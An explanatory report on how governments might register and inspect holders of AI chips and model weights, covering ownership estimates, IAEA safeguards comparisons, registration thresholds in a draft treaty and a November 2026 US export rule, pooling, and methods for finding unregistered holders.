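# Tracking AI chips and model weights across many small holders: registers, inspections and their costs

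## How registers and inspections work, and who holds AI chips and weights

Governments track many dangerous things, including nuclear material, radioactive sources, firearms and some chemicals, by listing who has them and sending inspectors to check the list. Researchers and officials have proposed similar schemes for artificial intelligence (AI), which would cover the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the files that training produces, called model weights.

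Registers and inspections are easiest to picture with a few large holders. An agency that watches five companies can learn where all their data centres are, keep a contact at each company and visit every site on a regular schedule. If the same agency had to watch five thousand holders, including start-ups, universities, resellers and hospitals, most of which had never dealt with an inspector, it would still need a complete list and a way to notice when something went missing. Five thousand is only an illustration, as the true number is unknown. It is an open question whether registers and inspections can work at that scale and whether the result would justify the expense.

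A holder is a person or organisation that possesses controlled items, whether or not they own them. A register is an official list of holders, or of items and their locations, kept up to date through required reports.

### The parts of a registry regime

A regime of this kind has four parts: declarations, transfer records, inspections and penalties. Each holder first declares what it has. When an item changes hands, the seller, the buyer or both report the transfer. The agency can then calculate what each holder should have today by adding arrivals to the declared stock and subtracting items that have left or been scrapped. Inspectors visit, count the items and compare the count with the calculated figure. Explaining every difference between the two is called reconciliation. Without penalties, such as fines, lost licences or prosecution, a dishonest holder would risk nothing by staying off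 the register.

No full register of AI chips exists, but customs data are a crude record of transfers, with an entry at each end. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap does not prove smuggling, since two countries' trade statistics often disagree for more ordinary reasons, but neither country's records alone would have revealed it.

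A physical count can also show that chips are missing. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from 2023 onwards, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, reports both figures. It treats the fate of the missing 50,000 as uncertain and allows that none of them may have reached China. An agency with a register could have demanded an explanation.

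Regimes also differ in whether they list items or holders. A register of items, like a vehicle register, gives each object an entry that follows it from owner to owner, so a theft shows up as a particular missing object. The workload grows with the number of objects and with every sale. A register of licensees, like a record of driving licences, lists only who may hold the thing, and suppliers check buyers against it. This takes far less work. A large cloud company with half a million chips would need one entry instead of half a million. But a licensed holder can pass its stock to someone else without leaving a trace in the register, unless another rule requires it to keep accounts.

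### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The best-known system of registers and inspections belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under this system, called safeguards, states declare their nuclear material and facilities, send regular accounts, and admit inspectors to check them. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two per location. It does this with about 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*.

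The agency's history also shows how each part can fail. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had been running secret enrichment facilities alongside the declared ones, which inspectors had visited and found in order. The IAEA responded with stricter rules, including unannounced visits where it has grounds for suspicion. Countries can also stop sending declarations. The IAEA (2025) reported that Iran had sent it no accounts of nuclear material since the attacks on Iranian facilities that June. The agency aims to detect within a month the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, and it cannot pursue that goal without such accounts.

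The IAEA let states with very little nuclear material sign a protocol that suspended most of the usual checks, which saved effort for decades. Its governing board tightened the terms in 2005, but some states never accepted the new version, and the IAEA now reports that it can no longer draw any safeguards conclusion for them.

### What AI chips and model weights are

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models in data centres. Computing capacity is commonly counted in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform each second by the same figure for the H100. A recent version of Google's TPU counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chips' specifications on paper and leaves out things that matter in practice,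 such as memory. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, raw capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold. A register that counted only H100-equivalents would miss part of the growth in agent capacity.

People propose controlling AI chips because the chips are physical, expensive and hard to do without. Each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, and five designers account for the large majority of the world's capacity. Training a leading model takes a cluster, which is a set of many thousands of chips connected to work on one job. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Compute accounting is the broader idea of tracking how many AI chips exist, who holds them and, in stricter schemes, what they are used for.

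Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A thief who copies it gets the product of a very expensive training run for almost nothing and can use it outside the developer's monitoring. That is the case for controlling weights, but control is difficult because copying leaves the original in place, so an inventory count would not reveal the theft.

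The holders of weights overlap with the holders of chips but are not the same group. Anyone with a computer can potentially hold a copy of an open-weight model, since anyone can download it. If a model's weights are not public, the organisations with a copy are its custodians, which include the developer and, often, the companies whose machines run the model. Epoch AI notes that the large cloud companies all host models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Each such arrangement is likely to put copies in more data centres.

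### Who holds the chips

Chip ownership is better documented than who holds model weights. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. As of late November 2026, this was the group's latest published estimate of that share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of a world total of around 20 million.

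Two other large owners rank behind the five. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about 852,000 H100-equivalents and Elon Musk's AI company xAI had about 550,000. Out of a world total of 20 million, the shares are roughly as follows.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Number of owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five large US companies | about 14 million | 71% | 5 |
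| CoreWeave | 852,000 | about 4% | 1 |
| xAI | 550,000 | about 3% | 1 |
| Chinese companies, through legal channels | about 1 million | just over 5% | unknown |
| Everyone else, including smuggled chips | about 3.4 million | about 17% | unknown |

Seven companies account for nearly four-fifths of the capacity. The last row is the remainder, and nearly all the small holders are either in that row or among the Chinese buyers.

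Much of that remainder probably belongs to neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. There are at least dozens of them, and some began as cryptocurrency miners. Computer Weekly's *Neoclouds* gives the example of Iris Energy, an Australian bitcoin miner that now sells AI computing under the name Iren. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for computing capacity, those fifteen average fewer than 57,000 H100-equivalents each, and the companies below them have even fewer.

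State-backed projects, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", overlap with this group. They made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and demand came mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Governments promote these projects, but companies own most of the chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the number of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025, as GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reports.

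Some organisations buy chips for their own use. They include businesses that want control over their data; Tesla disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025. They also include research bodies such as the US national laboratories, which use large clusters for scientific simulation as well as AI.

Chinese companies bought just over 5% of the world's capacity through legal channels, but Epoch AI does not break that figure down by buyer. A US rule of January 2026 could add to it by allowing case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could add up to a million chips. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips, which are additional, is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Some moved in huge consignments and some through many very small sellers. In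 2024 reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors on Chinese online marketplaces, many with a few dozen chips, and one of the cases in the study involves a college student with six.

### What nobody knows about the smallest holders

The table has little detail on small holders because of how Epoch AI makes its estimates. It starts from the chip makers' total sales, assigns what it can to the big buyers using company accounts and analysts' reports, and puts the rest under "Other". The last row contains 3.4 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting the central estimate for smuggled chips, and an amount equal to CoreWeave's holdings for the next fifteen neoclouds combined, leaves nearly 2 million, about twice CoreWeave's capacity. There is no public account of how many organisations share these chips.

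The figures also miss some chips and misplace others. The totals cover only five chip designers, starting in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the rest, and they still count chips that owners have retired. Nvidia often sells to server manufacturers, which may hold chips for weeks before the final buyer gets them. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the known computing clusters in China as a lower bound because so little information comes out of the country.

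A register of chip holders would also miss companies that use rented chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used nearly 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 15% of the world's stock, but they own very little of the hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The register would list the companies they rent from instead. It would also omit a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre abroad, and US export rules generally permit such rentals.

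### Holders and capacity

The work of running a register grows with the number of holders, because each one means a declaration to process, a contact to maintain and a site that someone may have to visit. Most of the risk, at least for training, depends on how much capacity they hold, because the strongest models need very large clusters. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, so one such run would need some tens of thousands. If five thousand holders equally shared the 3.4 million H100-equivalents in the last row, each would have about 680, and several dozen of them would have to pool and connect their chips to carry out one such run.

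An agency may still have reason to track small holders, even though they hold little of the capacity in the table. First, small lots add up when one buyer collects them, and by the central estimate the smuggled chips in China already come to more than xAI owned. Second, the stock is growing. The capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, and shipments of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of everything in the table. Small holders will probably have more capacity even if their share shrinks. Third, capacity is a poor guide to the danger from weights, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A small holder with a stolen copy may have all the hardware it needs.

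## Deciding who has to register

A register needs a threshold, the quantity above which a holder must register or accept checks. The threshold affects the size of the regime more than any other choice. Because a few companies own most AI chips, lowering it adds holders much faster than it adds computing capacity.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose cluster sizes follow a simple heavy-tailed distribution, in which the number of clusters above a size x is proportional to 1/x. Halving the registration threshold then doubles the number of clusters above it. If 50 clusters have more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, 500 have more than 1,000 and 31,250 have more than 16. Lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 16 would therefore multiply the number of registrants by 625.

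The real multiplier depends on how steeply the number of clusters rises as their size falls. If the number of clusters larger than size x is proportional to 1/x^a, the multiplier is 625^a, which is about 170 when a is 0.8 and about 2,300 when a is 1.2.

There is too little public data on small clusters to settle the exponent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 systems, compiled from company announcements, news reports and rankings. It includes only systems that had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when they started up, and its dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of global capacity. Coverage ranges from 43% of Meta's capacity to none of Apple's. Epoch AI, which maintained the data, set the minimum at 1,000 H100s for systems that started after 2024. Any count of 16-chip clusters is therefore an extrapolation from clusters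 at least sixty times as large. Epoch AI has since retired the dataset and refers readers to one on frontier data centres.

Total capacity gives a better estimate of the number of small holders. About 3.4 million H100-equivalents were outside the seven largest owners and the legal Chinese buyers at the end of 2025. If owners with between 16 and 10,000 H100-equivalents had all of it, and their sizes followed the 1/x pattern, the number of owners above size x would be C/x, and the capacity between two sizes would be C multiplied by the natural logarithm of their ratio. The ratio of 10,000 to 16 is 625, and its logarithm is about 6.44, so C is about 528,000 and the number of owners is about 33,000. Exponents of 0.8 and 1.2 instead of 1 give roughly 20,000 and 49,000. All three figures are probably too high, because some of the 3.4 million belongs to neoclouds with more than 10,000 and some is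 in holdings smaller than 16. They still suggest that a registration threshold of 16 would mean thousands of registrants, and quite possibly tens of thousands.

With an exponent of 1, the 33,000 owners divide as follows.

| Size of holding (H100-equivalents) | Owners | Combined capacity | Average holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | about 475 | 1.2 million | about 2,600 |
| 100 to 1,000 | about 4,750 | 1.2 million | about 260 |
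| 16 to 100 | about 27,700 | 1.0 million | about 35 |

Each tenfold cut in the registration threshold adds the same capacity but ten times as many owners as the previous cut. An agency that set the threshold at 1,000 H100-equivalents would deal with a few hundred organisations in this group. To reach the last million H100-equivalents, it would have to process nearly 28,000 declarations from organisations that hold an average of 35 each.

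These are counts of owners, and a count of clusters would be different. Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system on one continuous campus, so a company with several sites appears several times. In Epoch AI's list, the French cloud company Sesterce has three planned sites in France, which would be three entries under a rule that applied to clusters and one under a rule that applied to owners. A count of clusters can also miss owners. A company with ten chips in each of twenty offices owns 200 chips but has no cluster above 16.

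Several companies could be responsible for registering a single cluster. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of a large planned cluster in Abilene, Texas, and quotes a report that Oracle would lease the cluster from another party, then lease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Unless the rule specifies which of them must file, the agency could receive four declarations of the same chips or none. The simplest answer is to require whoever physically holds the chips to register, although the companies further along the chain are the ones that know what the chips are doing.

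### A line at sixteen chips

The detailed proposal with the lowest threshold comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor, and countries would have 120 days to comply.

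The registration line follows from the draft treaty's limits on training runs, which are measured by the total number of arithmetic operations used (FLOP). The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and requires approval for runs above 10^22. One H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so sixteen working at half speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. An owner just below the line could therefore carry out a run that requires approval without getting it, but would find a banned run impractical. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s could finish a banned run in 12 days.

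Scher and colleagues also wanted to leave ordinary people alone. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. A few old games consoles would not reach the threshold. The definition of a cluster has the same purpose. It covers chips in one place, chips that work on a task together, and chips joined by connections faster than a home or office would normally have.

Nvidia's H100s commonly come in servers of eight, so a company with two such servers is exempt, but if it adds a third in the same building, it must register all three. Some newer systems exceed the threshold in a single rack. A university department could easily be above it.

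Enforcement was a reason to set the threshold higher. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They expect a threshold of 16 to be a challenge to enforce, and chose it partly because a lower one would be harder still. Even so, they accept that it might have to drop to 8.

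One proposal is to reduce the number of sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would then have thousands fewer small sites to cover, but the agency would still have to find the owners first, and a hospital or defence contractor that bought its own chips to keep its data in-house would lose much of the benefit of owning them.

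Below the line, the draft would only require governments to make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so that they notice anyone assembling a new cluster. They would not have to record every chip. Scher and colleagues expect few chips to remain unregistered once the clusters are on the list. The trade in smuggled chips, which has many small sellers, is a reason to doubt this assumption.

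The case for a threshold of 16 depends on the rest of the treaty, which would also restrict research into better training methods. The threshold also reflects the treaty's aim. A government that wanted only to know who could train a leading model could set a much higher threshold.

### The American line of November 2026

The United States has set a higher threshold for a narrower purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, brought a new rule into force on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting round export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Chinese companies had been broadly free to rent chips abroad, but the rule now limits rentals above a certain quantity.

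According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to customers from listed countries. The list has 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the rule also covers Macau. Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* reports TechCrunch's estimate of roughly 750.

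That is about 47 times the treaty's threshold, and on the assumptions used above, a cluster of that size could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two weeks. Only about 650 of the 33,000 owners in the earlier example would have enough chips to cross the American threshold on their own.

The treaty's threshold counts the chips in a cluster, whoever uses them, while the American rule's threshold counts the computing power that a data centre supplies to particular customers. A site with 100,000 chips and no customers from listed countries is therefore below the American threshold, but one that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company is above it. The American rule does not create a register, since BIS learns about a data centre mainly when somebody applies for a licence.

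Counting customers also creates work for small suppliers, because a data centre has to know who owns its customers before it can tell whether it is over the limit. If it cannot or will not say, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and may not simply go ahead. Suppliers that need no licence must still warn the buyer that a later change of use could require one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Data centres that already supply more than the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

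To stop owners avoiding it by spreading chips over several sites, the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning separate sites whose networks let them work as a single pool. It also covers access through intermediaries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes. An owner can therefore become subject to the rule without buying anything, which a record of sales alone would not show. The rule is provisional, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

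The same rule formally ended an earlier plan to exempt small buyers. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, but an exception for small orders would have let a buyer receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without one. The new rule removes both the exception and a control on model weights, and states that the old rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The old rule therefore provides no evidence about how many buyers would have used the exception or split their orders to fit under it. Because the limit was annual, a buyer could have accumulated the equivalent of more than 5,000 H100s in three years without exceeding it.

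### How nuclear safeguards treat small quantities

Nuclear inspectors have worked for half a century with an exemption of this kind, the Small Quantities Protocol, for countries with very little nuclear material. Its limits include one kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium, ten tonnes of natural uranium and twenty tonnes of thorium. The protocol weights enriched uranium by its enrichment level, so a kilogram enriched to 20% counts as a fifth of a kilogram. H100-equivalents similarly weight chips by their speed.

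The IAEA assumes that a first bomb would take about eight kilograms of plutonium, so a country at the one-kilogram limit has about an eighth of that. The margin depends on physics, so it does not change over time.

The original protocol set a clear limit but gave the IAEA no good way to confirm that a country was below it. A country that signed did not have to send the agency an opening list of its material, and the agency gave up its right to routine checks. Under the tighter text of 2005, a country must submit the opening list and accept inspections if the agency asks for them, and a country that has a nuclear facility or plans to build one no longer qualifies. Roughly a hundred countries still have a protocol, about half of all countries under safeguards, and most of them have accepted the 2005 text.

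An exemption for small chip owners could copy either version. If owners below the line filed nothing, the agency, like the IAEA before 2005, could not tell a small holder from a large one that had failed to report. The alternative is to require a short declaration from everyone above a low line, and full accounts and regular visits only above a higher one. With lines at 16 and 1,000 chips, the earlier example gives about 32,500 short declarations and fewer than 500 full accounts, in addition to the very largest owners. The comparison with the IAEA is limited because the IAEA deals with about a hundred governments that know they have signed an agreement, while a chip agency would have to explain the form to tens of thousands of organisations, many of which would never have heard of it.

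### Pooling

The argument for exempting small holders is that they have a small part of the capacity, they are expensive to reach, and rules are most burdensome for those with no compliance staff. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly defends thresholds on training runs because they single out potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, academic institutions and individual researchers. It treats a threshold as a filter for deciding which systems need a closer look, since the amount of computation is only a rough guide to harm.

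One objection is that small holdings can add up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the problem to money laundering, where criminals split a large deposit into several small ones to stay under a bank's reporting limit. A developer could likewise divide its work among several cloud companies. Regulators of radioactive sources similarly worry that people could collect many weak ones. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers who want to avoid registration may be able to train powerful models on scattered hardware instead of the single large cluster that most proposals assume.

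How much the number of sites matters depends on what the register is meant to catch. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz said that the number of sites might grow while the number of owners stayed small, because only about a dozen companies own enough capacity for a leading model. An agency that tracked purchases by owner would still see those companies. Training across distant sites also needs a great deal of fibre-optic cable, which is hard to lay in secret, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. If cloud companies shared information with a government, it could spot a customer that had split its work among them.

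This answer works well for the most advanced models, whose needs have kept growing, but less well for smaller ones. Transformer itself notes that reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, needs less communication between chips and so is easier to spread out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a stronger sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. The paper takes this argument seriously and says that the largest training runs could become harder to detect within a decade.

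Pooling is a reason to add up holdings more carefully, but it is less useful for deciding where to set the threshold. The American rule adds up holdings through its linked-sites clause. The draft treaty forbids governments to break up clusters to bring them under the threshold, and forbids owners of exempt chips to network them into something larger. Both therefore depend on how chips are connected and used, which an inspector cannot establish by counting them. As worded, the American clause may also miss a customer that rents separately from several unconnected companies, because it covers sites that operate as one pool. The exporters' duty to ask about customers does not obviously help, since each company would see only its own share of the rentals.

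A registration threshold of 16 makes pooling harder than one of 750, because more exempt owners have to take part and each one might talk. But the lower threshold would mean tens of thousands of registrants, and a buyer who used several company names would evade either one unless the agency could find out who was behind them.

### A line that keeps moving

The other objection is harder to answer, because it applies even if nobody cheats. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the amount needed has historically fallen threefold a year, so a threshold meant to keep covering a given level of ability has to fall just as fast. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents in late 2025, it would be about 5 after one year, below 2 after two years, and roughly 0.6 after three, which is less than a single H100.

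| Years after the line is set | Line needed to keep pace (H100-equivalents) | Owners above it, if the 1/x pattern held |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | about 33,000 |
| 1 | 5.3 | about 100,000 |
| 2 | 1.8 | about 300,000 |
| 3 | 0.6 | about 900,000 |

The last rows should not be taken literally, since the pattern must break down somewhere as holdings approach a single chip. The direction is clear, however, and the table assumes that nobody buys more chips. The average also hides jumps, and a regulator might get no warning of the next one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, roughly two years' progress at once.

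Cheaper and faster hardware adds to the problem. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of each chip in the leading systems rose 1.6-fold a year. A threshold set in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips, but it takes fewer physical chips to reach it as they improve. The treaty's threshold keeps hobbyists out of scope because reaching it cost $500,000 at 2025 prices, and that cost will probably fall.

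A government could avoid this by defining the line relative to the largest systems, as Pilz and colleagues did for their dataset. In March 2025 the leading system, at xAI, had 200,000 chips, so their 1% floor was about 2,000. The performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, which would have lifted the floor to about 5,000 a year later. Such a line keeps the register short and focused on the leaders, but it also lets increasingly capable small owners go unregistered. The ratio between a line that rises 2.5-fold a year and one that falls threefold grows 7.5-fold a year, so no compromise between them lasts long. Regulators have to decide whether the register should cover the leading systems or all systems above a fixed level of danger.

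Keeping the threshold fixed doesn't solve the problem either, because growth pushes more and more cases over it. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold for chips would likewise cover more companies as they bought more chips, but it would still miss developers who needed less computation.

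The draft treaty lets its technical director change the cluster line at once where delay would be a security risk, though after thirty days the change needs the approval of a council on which the United States and China each have a veto. The line can therefore be lowered quickly, but a lower line covers more owners. Scher and colleagues accept that a line falling indefinitely would end at ordinary consumer computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. For this reason their treaty also restricts research into more efficient training, a far more intrusive measure than a register of chips. Without such restrictions, a low line could give at most a few years of oversight of small owners, and an agency would have to weigh that against the cost of registering them all.

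## Finding and listing the chips that already exist

After setting a threshold, a government has to find the holders above it. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and a register that began with new sales would leave them out. To list these chips, the agency orders holders to declare what they have, collects sales records from chip makers and server vendors, compares the two lists, and then investigates the differences.

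The agency could look for data centres instead, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider that less reliable. Hidden data centres may be hard to detect, and as developers get better at training one model across several sites, a search for a single enormous building could miss a large project. Advanced chips, by contrast, all come from a few factories.

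### Declarations and sales records

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, holders above the 16-chip threshold would report to their own government. Reports cost the agency little, but they come only from holders who know about the rule and obey it. The treaty's authorities would also collect several years of sales records, which don't depend on the holder's honesty, from large chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, smaller ones such as Cerebras and Groq, and companies that build chips into servers, such as Dell and Supermicro.

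Few companies would have to hand over records. Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis thought that a rule on newly made chips would need the cooperation of only two or three American vendors, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market. The number of vendors is now a little higher, since Google has begun to sell its chips as well as rent them out. Huawei's records are in China, where an American agency could not demand them.

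The main weakness of a sales record is that it names the first buyer, which is often a server manufacturer. The agency then needs the manufacturer's records, and perhaps a reseller's, to find the final buyer. Even then, the final buyer's name on the invoice may not resemble the name on any declaration. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that data-centre developers and outside investors sometimes own computing capacity jointly with an AI company, through a company set up for the purpose.

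Matching chips is easier than matching company names. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk points out that manufacturers already mark each advanced chip with a unique number that is relatively hard to remove. If declarations and sales records both included these numbers, a computer could compare them chip by chip.

No government has both lists. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 working paper from the Center for a New American Security, found that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no reliable way to know where exported chips should be. It proposed attaching a reporting duty to export licences that BIS would normally approve. That would cover only exports, and Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

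Once the agency has both lists, each difference between them is a lead. A company that bought chips but declared none may have resold or scrapped them, or may be hiding them. A company that declared chips but appears in no sales record probably bought them second-hand, and the agency can ask who sold them and who else bought from the same seller.

### The proposed timetable

Scher and colleagues set a deadline for each size of cluster, counted from the day the treaty takes effect. The deadlines are their own estimates, and no government has tried to meet them. In the table, a banned run uses 10^24 FLOP on chips working at half speed. The power figures assume 700 watts per H100, doubled for cooling and other equipment, in line with Epoch AI's rule of thumb.

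| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for listing all clusters above this size | Time to finish a banned run | Power draw | Methods rated very useful to a national authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | day 1 | 1.2 days | 14 MW | declarations, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 1,000 | day 10 | 12 days | 1.4 MW | declarations, sales records, inspections, interviews |
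| 100 | day 100 | 117 days | 140 kW | declarations, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, stings, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | year 2 | 2 years | 22 kW | declarations, payments to owners, stings, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | never | 32 years | 1.4 kW | none |

Each deadline falls at or just before the time a cluster at its size threshold would need to finish a banned run. But clusters slightly below a threshold have a much later deadline. For example, the authorities would have until day 100 to find a cluster of 900 chips, which could finish a banned run in 13 days.

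The plan for Day 1 is plausible only because governments would already be tracking clusters above 1,000 before the treaty took effect. On the first day, they would send staff to the largest data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. Scher and colleagues expect this to cover most chips quickly, because most are in a few large facilities. They estimate the pace from a distribution fitted to Pilz and colleagues' dataset, so the estimate is least certain for small clusters.

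The later stages involve far more holders. In the earlier example with 33,000 owners, the authorities would have to find about 475 between day 1 and day 10, another 4,750 by day 100, and 27,700 more by the end of the second year. That is about 50 a day throughout, compared with about eight a day for the IAEA's 3,000 annual field checks. National authorities would share the work, but most have never inspected a computer.

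### Where each method stops working

As sites get smaller, satellites and electricity data are the first detection methods to fail. A site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has a large footprint, its own substation and a strong heat signature, and the transmission lines that feed the very largest sites are visible from space. Burying those lines would take a long time, and satellites could see the digging. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter, in case one is a disguised data centre. For sites with 1,000 chips, they rate satellites as only somewhat useful and no longer count on electricity data. A 16-chip cluster draws about 22 kilowatts, which is normal for a commercial building.

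Sales records work well down to about 1,000 chips and become less reliable at 100, probably because small lots more often pass through resellers. For foreign inspectors, who would use them to check on other governments, sales records are rated very useful down to 16 chips, because even a secret state project probably bought its chips through ordinary channels at some point.

Inspections can confirm suspicions about sites of almost any size, but inspectors first need to know where to look. Scher and colleagues rate inspections very useful for sites with as few as 100 chips and only somewhat useful at 16 chips. Interviews also become less useful as sites get smaller. A large data centre needs researchers, electricians and cooling engineers, any of whom might mention it, but perhaps only two people know about three servers in a back room. Informants who volunteer information are somewhat useful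 to a national authority at every size down to 16 chips, and very useful to foreign inspectors, who have few other ways to learn about a government's secret site.

For the smallest clusters, the plan relies on incentives and police work. Governments could buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into a monitored building. They could also buy and destroy broken chips so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. Undercover officers could pose as buyers or sellers. Chip makers could add location tracking to a software update and bundle it with security fixes, though an owner with something to hide could refuse the update.

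### Estimating how many holders are on neither list

Comparing two incomplete lists of holders can show roughly how many are missing from both. Biologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose 4,000 holders declare chips, 5,000 appear in sales records and 3,200 are on both lists. Of the 5,000 known buyers, 64% declared. If holders in general declare at the same rate, the 4,000 who declared are 64% of all holders, so there are 4,000 / 0.64 = 6,250 holders.

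| | In sales records | Not in sales records |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | 3,200 | 800 |
| Did not declare | 1,800 | 450 (estimated) |

The agency has the names of 5,800 holders and can infer that about 450 more exist, for an estimated total of 6,250. With lists this long, chance would shift that estimate by only about 60 up or down. Errors in the assumptions could shift it much further.

The method assumes that the agency recognises every holder that is on both lists. If it failed to match 320 of the 3,200 because their names differed between the lists, the estimate would rise to about 6,900 and inspectors would search for holders that did not exist. The method also assumes that being on one list makes a holder no more likely to be on the other. A company that buys openly from Dell is probably more likely to file a declaration, which would make the estimate too low.

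Smuggled chips violate that second assumption. The sales record lists the front company that bought them, and the final holder declares nothing, so the final holder cannot appear on either list. If 1,000 companies held only smuggled chips, the true total would be 7,250, but the formula would still give 6,250.

An agency could check whether both lists miss a whole class of holders by looking up names from an unconnected source, such as an arrested smuggler's customer records. If the estimate were right, about 93% of those customers would be on at least one list. A much lower share would mean that the lists were missing such a class.

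The agency can also count the chips themselves. Subtracting declared chips from chip makers' total sales gives the number unaccounted for, as it did at Megaspeed. This reveals smuggled chips that a count of holders would miss, but the difference also includes scrapped chips and doesn't show who has the rest.

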